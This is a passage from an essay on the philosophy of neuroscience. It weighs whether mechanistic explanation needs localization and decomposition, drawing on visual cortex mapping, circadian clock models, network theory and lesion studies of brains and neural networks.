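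Damage experiments can miss divisions that exist. The psychologist Karl Lashley concluded in 1950 that only the first stages of sensory processing and the control of movement had their own areas in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thought damage elsewhere reduced performance in proportion to the amount of tissue lost. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, describes how recordings from single neurons changed this view. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed animals simple patterns and recorded which neurons fired more often. In the area to which Munk had attributed vision, the cells seemed only to pick out edges. Hubel, Wiesel and others therefore looked further forward in the brain, and found areas whose cells responded to motion, colour, shape or the identity of objects. Some of these areas lay in tissue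 that Lashley had treated as undivided, so his method was at least partly why he found no separate tasks there.

The early claim that the occipital lobe does the seeing was wrong but useful, like Broca's proposal about speech. Bechtel, in *Mechanism, Dynamics, and Visual Experience*, recommends making such claims on purpose. On a view he developed with the philosopher Robert McCauley, a researcher with only thin evidence provisionally identifies a brain area with a process. If the two are the same thing, whatever is true of one must be true of the other, so every mismatch suggests another experiment. For example, people see faces and colours as well as edges, so if an area responds only to edges, something else must process faces and colours.

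Researchers have the best evidence for what a brain area does when results from several methods agree. Bechtel's example is the middle temporal area, or MT. Damage to MT impairs the perception of motion, its neurons respond to moving things, and electrical stimulation there affects judgements of motion. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. A neuron might respond to motion without the rest of the brain using its response, and damage might impair perception only because it cuts fibres passing through the area. If stimulating the neurons also alters what an animal perceives, both possibilities become much less likely.

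Experimenters who record from cells can find responses only to the stimuli they present, and better electrodes will not remove this limitation. *The Neuroscience of Vision III*, a set of Bechtel's lecture slides, illustrates this with the work of David Van Essen and Jack Gallant. They looked for cells that respond to patterns such as spirals and circles, rather than the usual straight bars, and found them in two areas that others had already studied. The slides raise the question of what else to look for. Nobody can answer it completely, so every statement that an area "does" motion or shape is provisional.

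### Looking around: from a list of areas to a map

A list that assigns edges to one visual area, motion to another and objects to a third leaves out which areas send signals to which and how they affect each other's activity.

The best-known attempt to fill this gap is a map of the macaque monkey's cortex by Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*. They compiled it from published experiments in which anatomists injected a dye or other tracer into one area and saw where it travelled. The map has 32 areas, of which 25 are mainly or entirely visual and the rest receive substantial visual input. Each area could send fibres to 31 others, which makes 992 possible connections. Anatomists had reported 305 of them, or 31 per cent, so the average area sends fibres to between nine and ten others. If one area sends fibres to another, it usually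 receives some in return.

The vertical order of the areas on the map depends on where the fibres between them end. Fibres that end mainly in the fourth of the cortex's six layers count as ascending, and fibres that avoid that layer count as descending. The fibres from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to its neighbour V2 end mostly in V2's fourth layer, and the fibres from V2 back to V1 avoid V1's fourth layer, so V2 goes above V1. Felleman and Van Essen applied this rule to one pair after another and obtained ten levels. A consistent order was not guaranteed, because the anatomy could have put A above B, B above C and C above A. They did find some irregularities, more of them towards the top, and thought that much of the frontal lobe might not fit the scheme.

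Levels here are based on where fibres end, not on part-whole relations as in the theory of mechanisms. V2 is above V1, for example, but V1 is not a part of V2. Seven areas share the seventh level, and some routes skip levels, such as the direct one from V1 to MT, so the map does not show a single line of processing.

A complete map of the visual system is not enough to work out what the system will do. According to *The Neuroscience of Vision III*, researchers who have decomposed the system into parts also need to recompose it. A diagram is one way to start, but it is static. An animation moves, but its maker, not the parts, determines the movement. In a mathematical model, by contrast, each part is a variable, equations specify how strongly each part affects the others, and the behaviour of the whole follows from the equations.

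Two areas are enough to show why connection strengths matter. Suppose area A receives a signal of strength 10 from the eye and passes its activity on to area B, which returns half of it to A. A's activity starts at 10, rises to 15 after one round trip and 17.5 after two, and approaches 20. If the returning signal is equally strong but reduces A's activity, A goes from 10 to 5, to 7.5, to 6.25, and settles near 6.7. As long as less comes back than went out, the activity settles at *s*/(1 − *f*), where *s* is the signal from the eye and *f* is the fraction that returns, counted as negative if it reduces A's activity. The diagram is the same in both cases, with two areas and two arrows. An experimenter who recorded A only at the first moment would also measure 10 in both cases and learn nothing about the feedback.

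### How separate are the areas?

The number of connections to a cortical area is a poor measure of their influence on it. Judged by number alone, the cortex seems nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with only weak interactions between its areas. Markov and colleagues (2013) report that connections between areas make up only about 20 per cent of the total, and those reaching beyond neighbouring areas about 5 per cent. But they also describe the input that reaches an area from below the cortex and from distant areas as sparse, and suppose that local circuits amplify it. V1 depends on such sparse input from below the cortex for its signals from the eyes.

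Bechtel thinks the connections between areas undermine near decomposability. The visual system has as many fibres running backwards through the supposed stages as forwards, and even more running sideways. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, has a more general influence. When its cells fire in a rhythm of about ten cycles a second, they relay signals to and from the cortex. At about six cycles, they instead draw cortical cells into the rhythms of drowsiness and early sleep. How MT responds to a moving object therefore depends partly on how awake the animal is.

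He proposes a different description, the "small-world" network, which has two measurable properties. Clustering is the proportion of possible connections among a unit's neighbours that exist. Path length is the average number of steps in the shortest route between two units. In a ring of 1,000 units, each connected to the five nearest on either side, clustering is high, at two-thirds, but the average path is about 50 steps. If the same number of connections run between random pairs, the average path is only about three steps, but clustering falls to about one per cent. The mathematicians Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in 1998 that moving a small share of the ring's connections to random places greatly shortens the paths and leaves most of the clustering intact. Units in a cluster can then specialize while short paths still connect them to the rest of the network.

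Olaf Sporns and Jonathan Zwi later found high clustering and short paths in the macaque's cortex, partly from the Felleman and Van Essen data. The clustering is more informative than the short paths, which are weak evidence because a map this dense would have them even if its connections were random. If 31 per cent of the possible connections among 32 areas were placed at random, about 95 per cent of the pairs without a direct connection would still be two steps apart.

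Clusters can also form without the step-by-step assembly of Simon's watchmakers. Bechtel thinks that evolution more often enlarges or duplicates an existing part and lets regions of it specialize. He describes a simulation by Pulin Gong and Cees van Leeuwen in which each unit has an activity *x* that moves at every step towards 1 − 1.7*x*², which makes it fluctuate erratically. Each unit's activity is also pulled towards that of the units connected to it. The program repeatedly cuts a unit's connection to the neighbour least in time with it and connects it to the non-neighbour most in time with it. This turns a randomly connected network into a small world. The network had no task, so the simulation shows how clusters could arise but not that they would do different jobs.

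### When one sense changes another

Forest's main evidence for looking around comes from experiments that involve more than one sense. Three experiments challenge, to differing degrees, the older view that each sense processes its own input independently and the results are brought together only later, in areas that serve several senses. On that view, the separate senses would be modules by Fodor's strict definition, closed to outside influence.

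In the McGurk effect, which Harry McGurk and John MacDonald reported in 1976, watching a face pronounce one syllable changes how people hear a recording of another. For example, many people hear "da" when a recording of "ba" is played while they watch lips form "ga".

In the parchment-skin illusion, which Veikko Jousmäki and Riitta Hari described in 1998, people rub their hands together while listening to the sound of the rubbing. When experimenters boost the high frequencies in that sound, the skin feels dry and papery.

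Both illusions show that one sense can alter the experience of another, but neither shows where in the brain this happens. The brain could process sound and sight separately, then combine the results at a late stage that determines what people report. A defender of one-way processing could therefore accept both illusions.

The third experiment is harder to dismiss because it measured activity in visual cortex. Emiliano Macaluso and colleagues showed people a flash of light and sometimes added an unexpected vibration to a hand they could not see. When the touch and the flash were at the same place, activity increased in the occipital lobe on the side opposite the flash, the side that processes it. On the older view, touch should have had no effect there. A general rise in alertness is also a less likely explanation, because its effect would not depend on whether the touch and the flash were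 at the same place.

The route the touch signal takes is less clear. It might come back down from areas that serve several senses or arrive more directly. Anatomists have found fibres that run from auditory cortex to V1, and Forest reports that some effects between the senses happen too early for feedback from higher areas to explain them. He expects that forward, backward and sideways connections all play a part. Any of these routes would refute the strict modular view.

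The vibration changed the occipital lobe's response to a flash, but this does not make the lobe an organ of touch. Forest concludes that such areas are "domain-dominant" rather than "domain-specific". Predators and prey make noise when they move, so he says an animal probably benefits if its visual areas give priority to a place where another sense has just detected something.

### Can looking around replace looking down?

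When a system's parts have distinct tasks, looking around supplements looking down. A researcher has to know what a visual area responds to before asking how touch or sleepiness changes that response. Looking around could replace looking down only in a system whose parts have no distinct tasks, like the four-unit memory, where no connection held a memory of its own.

At the scale of whole brain areas, vision is clearly the first case. MT contributes to motion perception in a way that other areas do not, and the discovery of feedback did not change that. Bechtel calls the visual system a complex integrated system and says identifying areas is "just a first step".

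The answer may be different inside an area. Forest describes research on the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, where single cells respond to fairly simple shapes or textures. A complex object activates several cells with overlapping preferences, and their combined activity represents it. If so, no single cell has the task of recognizing a dog, even though the area as a whole has a task. A system can therefore be decomposable at one scale and distributed at the next one down, so evidence about brain areas does not settle how the cells within them are organized.

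### Looking up: what the environment adds

Some facts about vision are hard to understand without considering the world outside the head. The psychologist James Gibson pointed out that when people move forward and look straight ahead, everything in view streams outwards from the point they are heading for. He called this pattern optic flow, and it specifies their direction and speed. In 1997 Charles Duffy and Robert Wurtz reported that neurons in MSTd, an area near MT, respond to differences in optic flow. An account of MSTd that left out movement through a world of visible surfaces would describe these responses but not explain what they are for.

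*The Neuroscience of Vision III* has a more dramatic example. A gannet diving for fish has to fold its wings just before it hits the water. If it folds them too soon it can't steer, and if it folds them too late it may injure itself. The psychologist David Lee argued that gannets time this by relying on how fast the target expands in their field of view.

A short calculation shows why this works. An object of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *w*/*d*. If the bird approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at the rate *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, which is the time left before contact. The width cancels out, and the bird doesn't need to know the distance or the speed. If a target takes up two degrees and is growing by one degree a second, contact is two seconds away at constant speed, and somewhat sooner for a diving bird, which accelerates.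 An investigator who missed this regularity might look in the gannet's brain for separate estimates of distance and speed, and for a part that divides one by the other, though the brain may contain neither the estimates nor the part.

David Marr, who founded much of the computational study of vision, held that the brain has to infer the scene from minimal cues, whereas Gibson thought that the light already contains rich information that animals pick up directly. The slides suggest that the two views are compatible. Marr wanted every account of vision to begin with what the system computes and why that is appropriate, and Gibson's work helps to answer those questions. An animal may not need to compute some things at all, since it can always look again.

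The body matters as well as the surroundings. Some neurons in the parietal lobe respond differently to the same image on the retina depending on where the eyes are pointing. Because the eyes move, the brain has to combine their direction with the image's position on the retina to reach for an object. For example, if an image falls ten degrees to the right of centre while the eyes are turned twenty degrees to the left, the object is ten degrees to the left of where the head is facing.

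Forest distinguishes this from the more radical claim that perception itself takes place partly outside the head. He argues that even if all the processing is internal, one has to look up to find out why it takes the form it does.

The philosopher Kari Theurer objects that this "why" belongs to a different kind of explanation. In *“Looking Up” and “Looking Down”*, Theurer (2018) argues that information about what a mechanism is made of and information about its context answer different types of question, and that the two explanations run in opposite directions. In Theurer's view, a mechanistic explanation concerns only what the mechanism is made of. Information about context gives a functional explanation, which the mechanism does not supply but which people usually also need to understand a phenomenon.

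The gannet example supports the distinction. A description of the inputs and connections that make a gannet's neurons respond to expansion, however detailed, doesn't explain why such neurons are useful for diving. Forest accepts something similar for the inferotemporal cortex, where explaining the inhibition that makes a cell selective doesn't explain what the cell contributes to recognition. So the dispute is partly about whether the word "mechanistic" should cover both kinds of explanation.

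In practice, the two questions are more closely connected than Theurer's division might suggest. Gibson had described optic flow decades before Duffy and Wurtz tested neurons with it. A physiologist who hadn't considered what a moving animal sees would have had little reason to try expanding patterns, and could have recorded from MSTd for years without discovering what its cells do.

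## The philosophical dispute: is explanation still mechanistic when decomposition fails?

Bechtel and Richardson ended with networks that can be explained by their units and connections, even though no unit has a recognizable task of its own. They still called such explanations mechanistic. Some philosophers think this stretches the word too far. They hold that an explanation without decomposition isn't mechanistic, and that neuroscience already contains many such explanations. The mechanists who reply disagree with each other, with some defending decomposition and others prepared to do without it.

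### Watt's governor and its equations

Timothy van Gelder's 1995 paper "What might cognition be, if not computation?" made Watt's governor a standard example in this debate. Van Gelder was attacking the idea that a mind consists of homunculi, philosophers' term for components that each perform one operation. He thought such components usually come with internal representations, computations on those representations, and a repeating sequence of steps.

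1. A computer program that governed a steam engine would work in separate steps.
2. In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, so any division of the process into separate operations would be arbitrary.
3. Describing this relationship requires differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes from the current values of all of them.
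4. The governor still controls the engine. A system can therefore do a job without parts that each carry out a step of it, and minds may work this way too.

Bechtel answers that the governor's parts do have tasks, though not the same ones as the program's. He draws on how people explain the device. Anyone explaining why it needs the arms has to say that they swing outwards as they turn, and then how this helps to control the engine.

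Van Gelder's own equation for the arms supports this reply. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω is the speed of the engine, then

acceleration of θ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* × (rate of change of θ).

Here *n* depends on the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction at the hinges. The rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction slows them. Van Gelder introduced the equation by imagining the arms disconnected from the valve, so that the engine's speed no longer depends on them. When the engine runs at a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle where cos θ = *g*/(*ln*²ω²). If the arms are 20 centimetres long and the spindle turns as fast as the engine, they hang straight down until the engine reaches about 67 turns a minute. At 80 turns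 they settle at about 46 degrees, and at 100 turns at about 63.

An engineer can therefore study the arms without the valve, and the same equation still holds after someone reconnects it. Decomposition requires only this much independence, which parts can have even while they continuously affect each other. But nobody can work out the whole engine's behaviour from the arms alone. Its speed may settle or keep swinging above and below the target, depending on the friction and on how strongly the engine responds to the valve. Predicting which will happen requires solving the equations for the arms and the engine together. Van Gelder was right that explaining the governor requires differential equations, but these equations still describe its parts.

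This means van Gelder cannot use his example, but it does not show that brains have working parts. Bechtel also complained more generally that critics of decomposition consider only the extremes. For instance, the psychologist Guy van Orden had contrasted fully isolated processing streams with an undivided whole, leaving out the integrated systems in between.

Bechtel also cited a 1991 experiment in which a system learned to divide tasks among its parts. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto built the system from three separate neural networks and a fourth that determined which of them responded to each input. They trained it to report either the identity of a letter or its location. Training assigned location to a network that connected its inputs directly to its outputs, and identity to one with a layer of units in between. This is good evidence that learning can distribute tasks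 among existing parts, but weaker evidence that an undivided network would develop parts, because the experimenters had supplied the separate networks.

### Explanations from network structure

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), the philosophers Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero made a broader argument, based on neuroscience rather than a steam engine. They were answering other philosophers who claimed that biology has no real alternative to mechanistic explanation. Their argument has three steps.

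1. Localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation.
2. Systems neuroscience, which studies how large numbers of neurons work together, contains explanations that violate both.
3. Mechanists must therefore either stretch their account to include these explanations or admit that there are counterexamples to it.

In a preprint of the same paper, Silberstein and Chemero (2012) claim that the violation holds on "any non-trivial construal" of the two terms. The word "non-trivial" matters because almost any system has parts of some sort, and nobody in the dispute denies that brains contain cells.

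According to Burnston's *Getting over Atomism*, the phenomena Silberstein and Chemero have in mind include cognitive capacities and "connectivity disorders" such as schizophrenia and autism. Distant parts of the brain influence each other in ways that depend on timing and circumstances. Silberstein and Chemero think the network's structure and the way activity develops on it explain these phenomena. They don't reject decomposition everywhere and regard the two kinds of explanation as complementary.

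The philosopher Charles Rathkopf has argued similarly that measures of a whole network can explain what a large system does when its individual components cannot. One of his examples is the spread of disease through a population. If 1,000 people form a ring, each in contact with the five nearest on either side, a disease that passes to every contact within a day reaches ten new people a day and needs 100 days to reach everyone. If the same number of contacts link people at random, it reaches almost everyone within about five days. The pattern of contacts accounts for the difference, so an explanation need not mention any particular person.

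Such an explanation still depends on people passing on the disease. We can ignore the differences between them because they all do the same thing, so swapping any two would not affect the speed of the epidemic. The areas of the visual cortex are not interchangeable in this way. If a surgeon could exchange MT, the area involved in motion perception, for one that responds to colour and keep every connection in place, the animal's vision would presumably change even though the network's structure would not. Network structure can therefore explain a system's behaviour by itself only to the extent that the units are interchangeable for the purpose. Silberstein and Chemero's argument is stronger for networks of similar units than for networks of specialized areas.

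### Tasks that change with context

Burnston accepts that context, timing and network structure affect what the parts of a brain do, but denies that decomposition therefore fails. He thinks the critics have assumed a demanding kind of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist describes what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and then explains the system by combining these fixed contributions. The facts the critics cite refute atomism, but they would refute decomposition in general only if atomism were the only kind.

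Burnston's alternative, contextualism, requires that researchers be able to say what each part does in a given context. It also requires that different parts have different profiles, where a part's profile is how its functions vary across contexts. A part may thus do several things, and researchers may have to divide a system differently for different tasks.

One of his examples is MT, which physiologists usually describe as an area for motion. Its cells also respond to depth, and stimulating them with a small current alters an animal's judgements of depth. In one study, 94 per cent of the cells were sensitive to both motion and depth. An atomist can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part if nearly every cell belongs to both. There is also no obvious single description that covers both functions and still distinguishes MT from other visual areas.

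In another example, monkeys performed two tasks using the same cells of the motor cortex, which helps control movement. In one task they reached for a target, and in the other they moved a computer cursor through an electrode that picked up the cells' activity. Ryan Canolty and colleagues compared each cell's firing with the beta rhythm, a fluctuation of 12 to 30 cycles a second in the surrounding electrical activity. The relation between a cell's firing and this rhythm was reliable within each task but differed between the two. Burnston concludes that the cells serve two functions, and that the background rhythm helps determine which one.

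His reply to Rathkopf uses research on memory by Andrew Watrous, Arne Ekstrom and others. People drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town, then answered questions about either the distances between the shops or the order of their visits. In both cases, activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, fluctuated in time with activity in frontal and parietal areas. The shared rhythm was 1 to 4 cycles a second for questions about distance and 7 to 10 for questions about order. The researchers also measured how many other areas each area was active with, and how often it lay on the shortest route between two others. The medial temporal lobe scored highest on both measures for both kinds of question. They took this as a reason to give it its own task, coordinating the slow rhythm while areas of the cortex reactivated particular memories. Rathkopf proposed measures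 of this kind as an alternative to decomposition, but here they helped researchers decompose the system.

That is a good answer to the claim that the two approaches exclude each other. It is weaker evidence for the proposed tasks, because most of these studies recorded activity without changing it, and a rhythm that accompanies a task may have no effect on it. Burnston points to experiments that did intervene. In one, disrupting the shared rhythm between the hippocampus and the frontal lobe impaired memory formation in mice. In another, weak currents that pushed frontal and parietal rhythms out of step interfered with people's choices between items of different value.

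Contextualism is also easier to satisfy than it appears. In the four-unit memory that stores patterns A, B and C, we can treat the recall of each pattern as a context. A connection supports a pattern if it pushes the units it joins towards their values in that pattern, and opposes it if it pushes them away.

| Connections | Recalling A | Recalling B | Recalling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | Support | Support | Oppose |
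| 1–3 and 2–4 | Support | Oppose | Support |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | Oppose | Support | Support |

One can say what every connection does in each context, and the three profiles differ. If supporting and opposing count as functions, the memory meets both of Burnston's conditions, even though it is a clear case of distributed representation. The table adds little to an explanation of recall, because one has to know the three patterns before filling it in. It is also a poor guide to new contexts, since an investigator who had tested connection 1–2 with A and B would wrongly expect it to support C as well.

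So the tasks that parts have within contexts must also carry over to contexts that nobody has tested. Burnston recognizes this and says that researchers should try to find out which changes of context alter a part's function. For example, MT represents depth in both moving and stationary objects, so one can expect it to do so whatever an object's speed. A decomposition explains more when the system has more of these regularities.

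Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love have raised a further problem. If a part's function depends on its context, an explanation has to include whatever produced that context, and then perhaps whatever produced that. Burnston replies that only research can show whether this regress stops in a particular system. He suggests that some changes in the brain's rhythms may act as resets, ending one arrangement before the next begins, but he admits that the idea needs more work. *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024) describes a more practical solution, which works where a cell has natural boundaries. According to the paper, cell biologists first identify the relevant cellular context and then define their molecular explanations relative to those boundaries.

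### Why a biological clock needs equations

In a 2010 paper, Bechtel and Abrahamsen replied to the critics with the example of research on circadian rhythms, the roughly daily cycles in sleep, hormones and other bodily functions. Researchers had found the parts of the mechanism first and needed equations afterwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen used this case to illustrate what they called dynamic mechanistic explanation, which combines an account of a mechanism's parts with a mathematical model of how those parts change over time.

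*Towards Mechanism 2.0* (Levy and Bechtel 2016) describes how the search for the clock began with ordinary localization. In 1972 Robert Moore and Victor Eichler reported that rats lost a daily hormone rhythm after damage to the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region near the base of the brain. In 1995 David Welsh and colleagues found that neurons from this region each kept their own daily rhythm when separated from one another. The clock therefore had to be inside the cell. Biologists looked for its genes and proteins and found a feedback loop in which certain proteins, as they accumulate, inhibit the genes that encode them.

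When there is plenty of protein, the cell makes less, so the level falls until the gene becomes active again. A loop like this can produce a rhythm, but the protein may just as well settle at a constant level, so the loop alone doesn't explain the rhythm. A simple model, much cruder than those biologists use, shows what determines the outcome.

Let *d* be the protein's level minus its average level, measured every four hours. If the feedback acts at once, the level changes over the next four hours by −*k* times the current *d*, where *k* is the strength of the feedback. If the cell takes four hours to turn a change in gene activity into a change in protein, the level instead changes by −*k* times the value of *d* four hours earlier. In every case below, *d* is 0 four hours before the start and 8 units at the start.

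| Hours | No delay, *k* = 0.5 | Delay, *k* = 0.5 | Delay, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −2 | −8 |
| 20 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.125 | −1 | 8 |
| 28 | 0.0625 | 0 | 8 |

Without a delay, the protein level returns to average and stays there. With a delay and weak feedback, it swings past the average, but the swings soon die away. With a delay and stronger feedback, the swings repeat every 24 hours indefinitely. A diagram of the loop would look the same in all three cases, with one arrow from the gene to the protein and another from the protein back to the gene to show inhibition.

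In this model, the swings keep a constant size only when *k* is exactly 1. They shrink at any lower value and grow without limit at any higher one. No cell could keep *k* at exactly 1, so a steady rhythm needs something the model leaves out. In a real cell, the amount of protein can't fall below zero, and the cell can make it only so fast. If feedback is strong enough to make small swings grow, these limits can stop large ones from growing further, and the rhythm then settles at a steady size. Models that include such limits are nonlinear, and most of them require a computer.

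The equations show whether this organization is enough to produce a rhythm, and under what conditions, which a list of parts does not. They also yield predictions. In the model with a delay, for example, weakening the feedback from 1 to 0.5 lengthens the cycle from 24 to 32 hours while the rhythm dies away.

An explanation of this kind needs both the parts and the equations, although a critic could say that the dynamics alone explains the rhythm and the parts add nothing. The same equation could describe a badly adjusted thermostat or the price of pigs. It explains a cell's daily rhythm only because *d* stands for the amount of a particular protein, the delay for the time the cell needs to make it, and *k* for how strongly the protein inhibits its own gene. Biologists can measure each of these, and an experimenter who altered one could check whether the rhythm changed as the model predicts.

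### Widening the notion of mechanism

Circadian clocks have identifiable parts with fairly clear tasks, so they don't count against Silberstein and Chemero's claim about explanations that lack such parts. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, turns that claim into a dilemma. If mechanistic explanation requires localization and decomposition, then the mechanists' philosophy is often false, because complex biological systems generally violate both. If it doesn't require them, the notion risks becoming so broad as to be trivial. According to the chapter, a mechanistic explanation differs from any other causal or dynamical one because it explains a whole by what composes it, so mechanists who gave this up would have nothing distinctive left.

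Levy and Bechtel favour a broader notion and deny that it is empty. They think philosophers have relied too much on examples that resemble household machines. A toaster has fixed parts inside a case, and the parts stay in the same arrangement between uses. Levy and Bechtel regard feedback and simulation as only a small departure from this, because the parts and their arrangement can remain the same. Other biological mechanisms depart from it much further.

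The bacterial clock, for instance, changes its arrangement as it runs. Its core consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, and a supply of ATP. KaiC can carry phosphate at two sites, and one site gains and loses its phosphate before the other. Each molecule therefore passes through four states in order: no phosphate, phosphate at the early site only, at both sites, and at the late site only. Because the two single-phosphate states differ, the mixture of states in the cell shows whether phosphate is building up or declining, and so the time of day. KaiA promotes the build-up when it binds to KaiC by itself. Once KaiB has attached to KaiC, KaiA moves to KaiB, and together they promote the decline.

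This clock depends on how many molecules are in each state, not just on the structure of any one of them. Levy and Bechtel give nerve impulses as another case. A nerve cell's firing depends on the concentrations of sodium and potassium inside and outside it, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled this firing successfully while knowing little about the molecules involved.

A mechanism can also gain and lose parts. About 600 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are active during only one stage of the cell's cycle of growth and division, so a group of proteins that regulates the cycle has different members at different times. Some mechanisms may exist only when a cell needs them. Researchers studying 418 yeast genes looked for pairs in which mutating both genes affected growth differently than their separate effects would predict, a sign that their proteins work together. They found 1,905 such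 interactions in normal conditions and 2,297 after adding a chemical that damages DNA. Most appeared in only one condition.

The edges of a mechanism may also be uncertain. Biologists looking for a molecule that counteracts one of the mammalian clock's proteins found SIRT1, which they already knew for its role in metabolism. Many other genes that change the clock's period when disrupted also belong to mechanisms with different functions. Researchers therefore decide where the clock ends partly on practical grounds. This is the regress that Hüttemann and Love worried about. Levy and Bechtel answer that researchers accept an approximate explanation and move the boundary outwards when the approximation is no longer good enough.

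Levy and Bechtel still call all of these cases mechanistic because biologists explain them by describing their parts and what those parts do. The term "mechanistic" still distinguishes one kind of explanation from others, because Levy and Bechtel exclude explanations that trace the events leading up to something, explanations of what a thing is for, and perhaps explanations from purely mathematical properties.

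Povich and Craver use "mechanism" just as broadly, so they count even networks without intermediate modules as mechanisms. They also require that anyone who knew all of a mechanism's parts, activities, organization and surroundings, and could put this knowledge together, would know how the whole will behave. This requirement keeps their notion from being trivial, because some physical systems may not meet it. In certain quantum experiments, the properties of separate particles do not appear to determine those of the pair, and Povich and Craver accept that mechanistic explanation may be impossible there.

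The charge of triviality also fails to separate two requirements that mechanists could give up. They can stop requiring that each part have a component task and still require that a whole be explained by what composes it. The account of the four-unit memory, for example, derives recall from units, connections and the way units add up their inputs. It gives up localization and functional decomposition but keeps composition, which the follow-up chapter itself treats as the essential feature.

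The broader notion is less informative, though. Nobody has shown that a brain or a cell fails Povich and Craver's test, and few mechanists expect one to, so we learn very little about an explanation in neuroscience by learning that it is mechanistic in this sense. The older notion implied that researchers should divide a system into tasks and look for the part that performs each one. Levy and Bechtel concede that this strategy is unlikely to succeed with the mechanisms they describe, and they recommend measuring concentrations over time and comparing the same system under different conditions. Burnston agrees with the critics that decomposition should remain the core of mechanism, and that a mechanist who abandoned it would be left with a weaker view. Widening the notion answers the objection that systems that resist decomposition have no mechanistic explanation, but it does not restore the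 method that made mechanistic explanation useful to researchers.

### Which disagreements are about words

Part of the dispute disappears when one applies the competing definitions to the same systems. Burnston thinks Silberstein and Chemero have in mind parts with fixed tasks. He requires only that parts have tasks within a context, and Povich and Craver require only organized parts that interact.

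| System | Fixed tasks | Tasks within a context | Organized, interacting parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterial clock | Doubtful, since KaiA's effect changes | Yes | Yes |
| Four-unit memory with three patterns | No | Yes, if supporting a pattern counts as a task | Yes |
| Quantum pairs of the kind Povich and Craver discuss | No | No | Possibly not |

Two philosophers could agree about every weight in the four-unit memory, what it will recall, and what happens when someone deletes a connection, and still disagree about whether it has a mechanistic explanation. No experiment would settle their disagreement, because they differ only about how to use the word "mechanistic". Much of the argument over whether mechanists have "stretched" their account or changed it is also only about how to use words.

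Other disagreements are about the systems themselves. Whether a network's structure explains its behaviour depends on whether its units are interchangeable. Researchers can investigate this by swapping units or comparing how they respond, and the answer may differ for people in an epidemic, areas of the cortex and cells within one area. Another such disagreement is over Silberstein and Chemero's claim that decomposition generally fails in systems neuroscience. The research Burnston describes counts against that claim at the scale of brain areas.

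How far a part's task carries over from one context to another is also an empirical question, and the answer largely determines how much work an explanation will take. Suppose ten circumstances, each either present or absent, could affect what a part does. If only two matter, and investigators can find out which, they have four contexts to study. If all ten matter in combination, they have 1,024, and what they learn in one may not help with the next. A contextualist could say that the part has a task in every context in both cases, but only in the first case could anyone use those tasks to predict what the part will do.

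## Damage experiments: what removing a part shows

Broca, Wernicke and Munk assigned tasks to parts of the brain by looking at what people or animals could no longer do after damage. Researchers do much the same with artificial neural networks when they use ablation, which means silencing a part to see how the output changes. If a system does worse at a task without a certain part, that part contributed to the task. But researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the part's job is to do the task or one step in it. They can test this inference by damaging a system whose design they already know and checking the conclusion against that design.

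### Double dissociation

When a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability may simply have been harder, so the loss does not show that the damaged part was devoted to it. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes KT, who could read regular words and invented words perfectly but only 47 per cent of irregular words, which break the usual rules of pronunciation, as "pint" does. Irregular words might be harder for any damaged brain, but this is less likely given another patient, WB, who could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones.

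Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one lesion impairs task X much more than task Y and another lesion does the reverse. The usual explanation is that the two tasks depend on separate parts. Many psychologists proposed that reading has one route that applies pronunciation rules and another that looks up whole words.

Damage to a single part can produce a double dissociation. This might happen if two tasks draw on the same resource but performance on them declines at different rates as the resource shrinks.

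| Patient | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 90% | 60% |
| Heavy damage | 20% | 40% |

One patient can do better at X than at Y, and another better at Y than at X, even though they differ only in how much of the same resource they have lost. This can be recognised when the first patient beats the second at both tasks. A more convincing double dissociation requires each patient to beat the other at one task. Two patients whom Bullinaria describes meet this requirement. PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. The usual inference is that the brain has separate parts for the meanings of concrete and abstract words.

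### A reading network with no part for either kind of word

In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) produced the same pattern by damaging a neural network. They were studying a reading disorder in which people misread "river" as "ocean" and confuse words that look alike, such as "scandal" and "sandals". Most patients read concrete words better than abstract ones.

The network learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs with similar spellings, one concrete and one abstract, such as "tart" and "tact". In the direct pathway, units for the letters fed ten intermediate units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units. This loop pulled a roughly correct pattern of meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned, much as the four-unit memory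 restored a missing value. A second, similar network turned the meaning into speech sounds.

Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, reasoning that a concrete noun has more properties that stay the same across contexts. After training, they removed random connections from one of five places at a time, at nine levels of severity. They repeated each combination of place and severity 50 times, for a total of 2,250 lesions.

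| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
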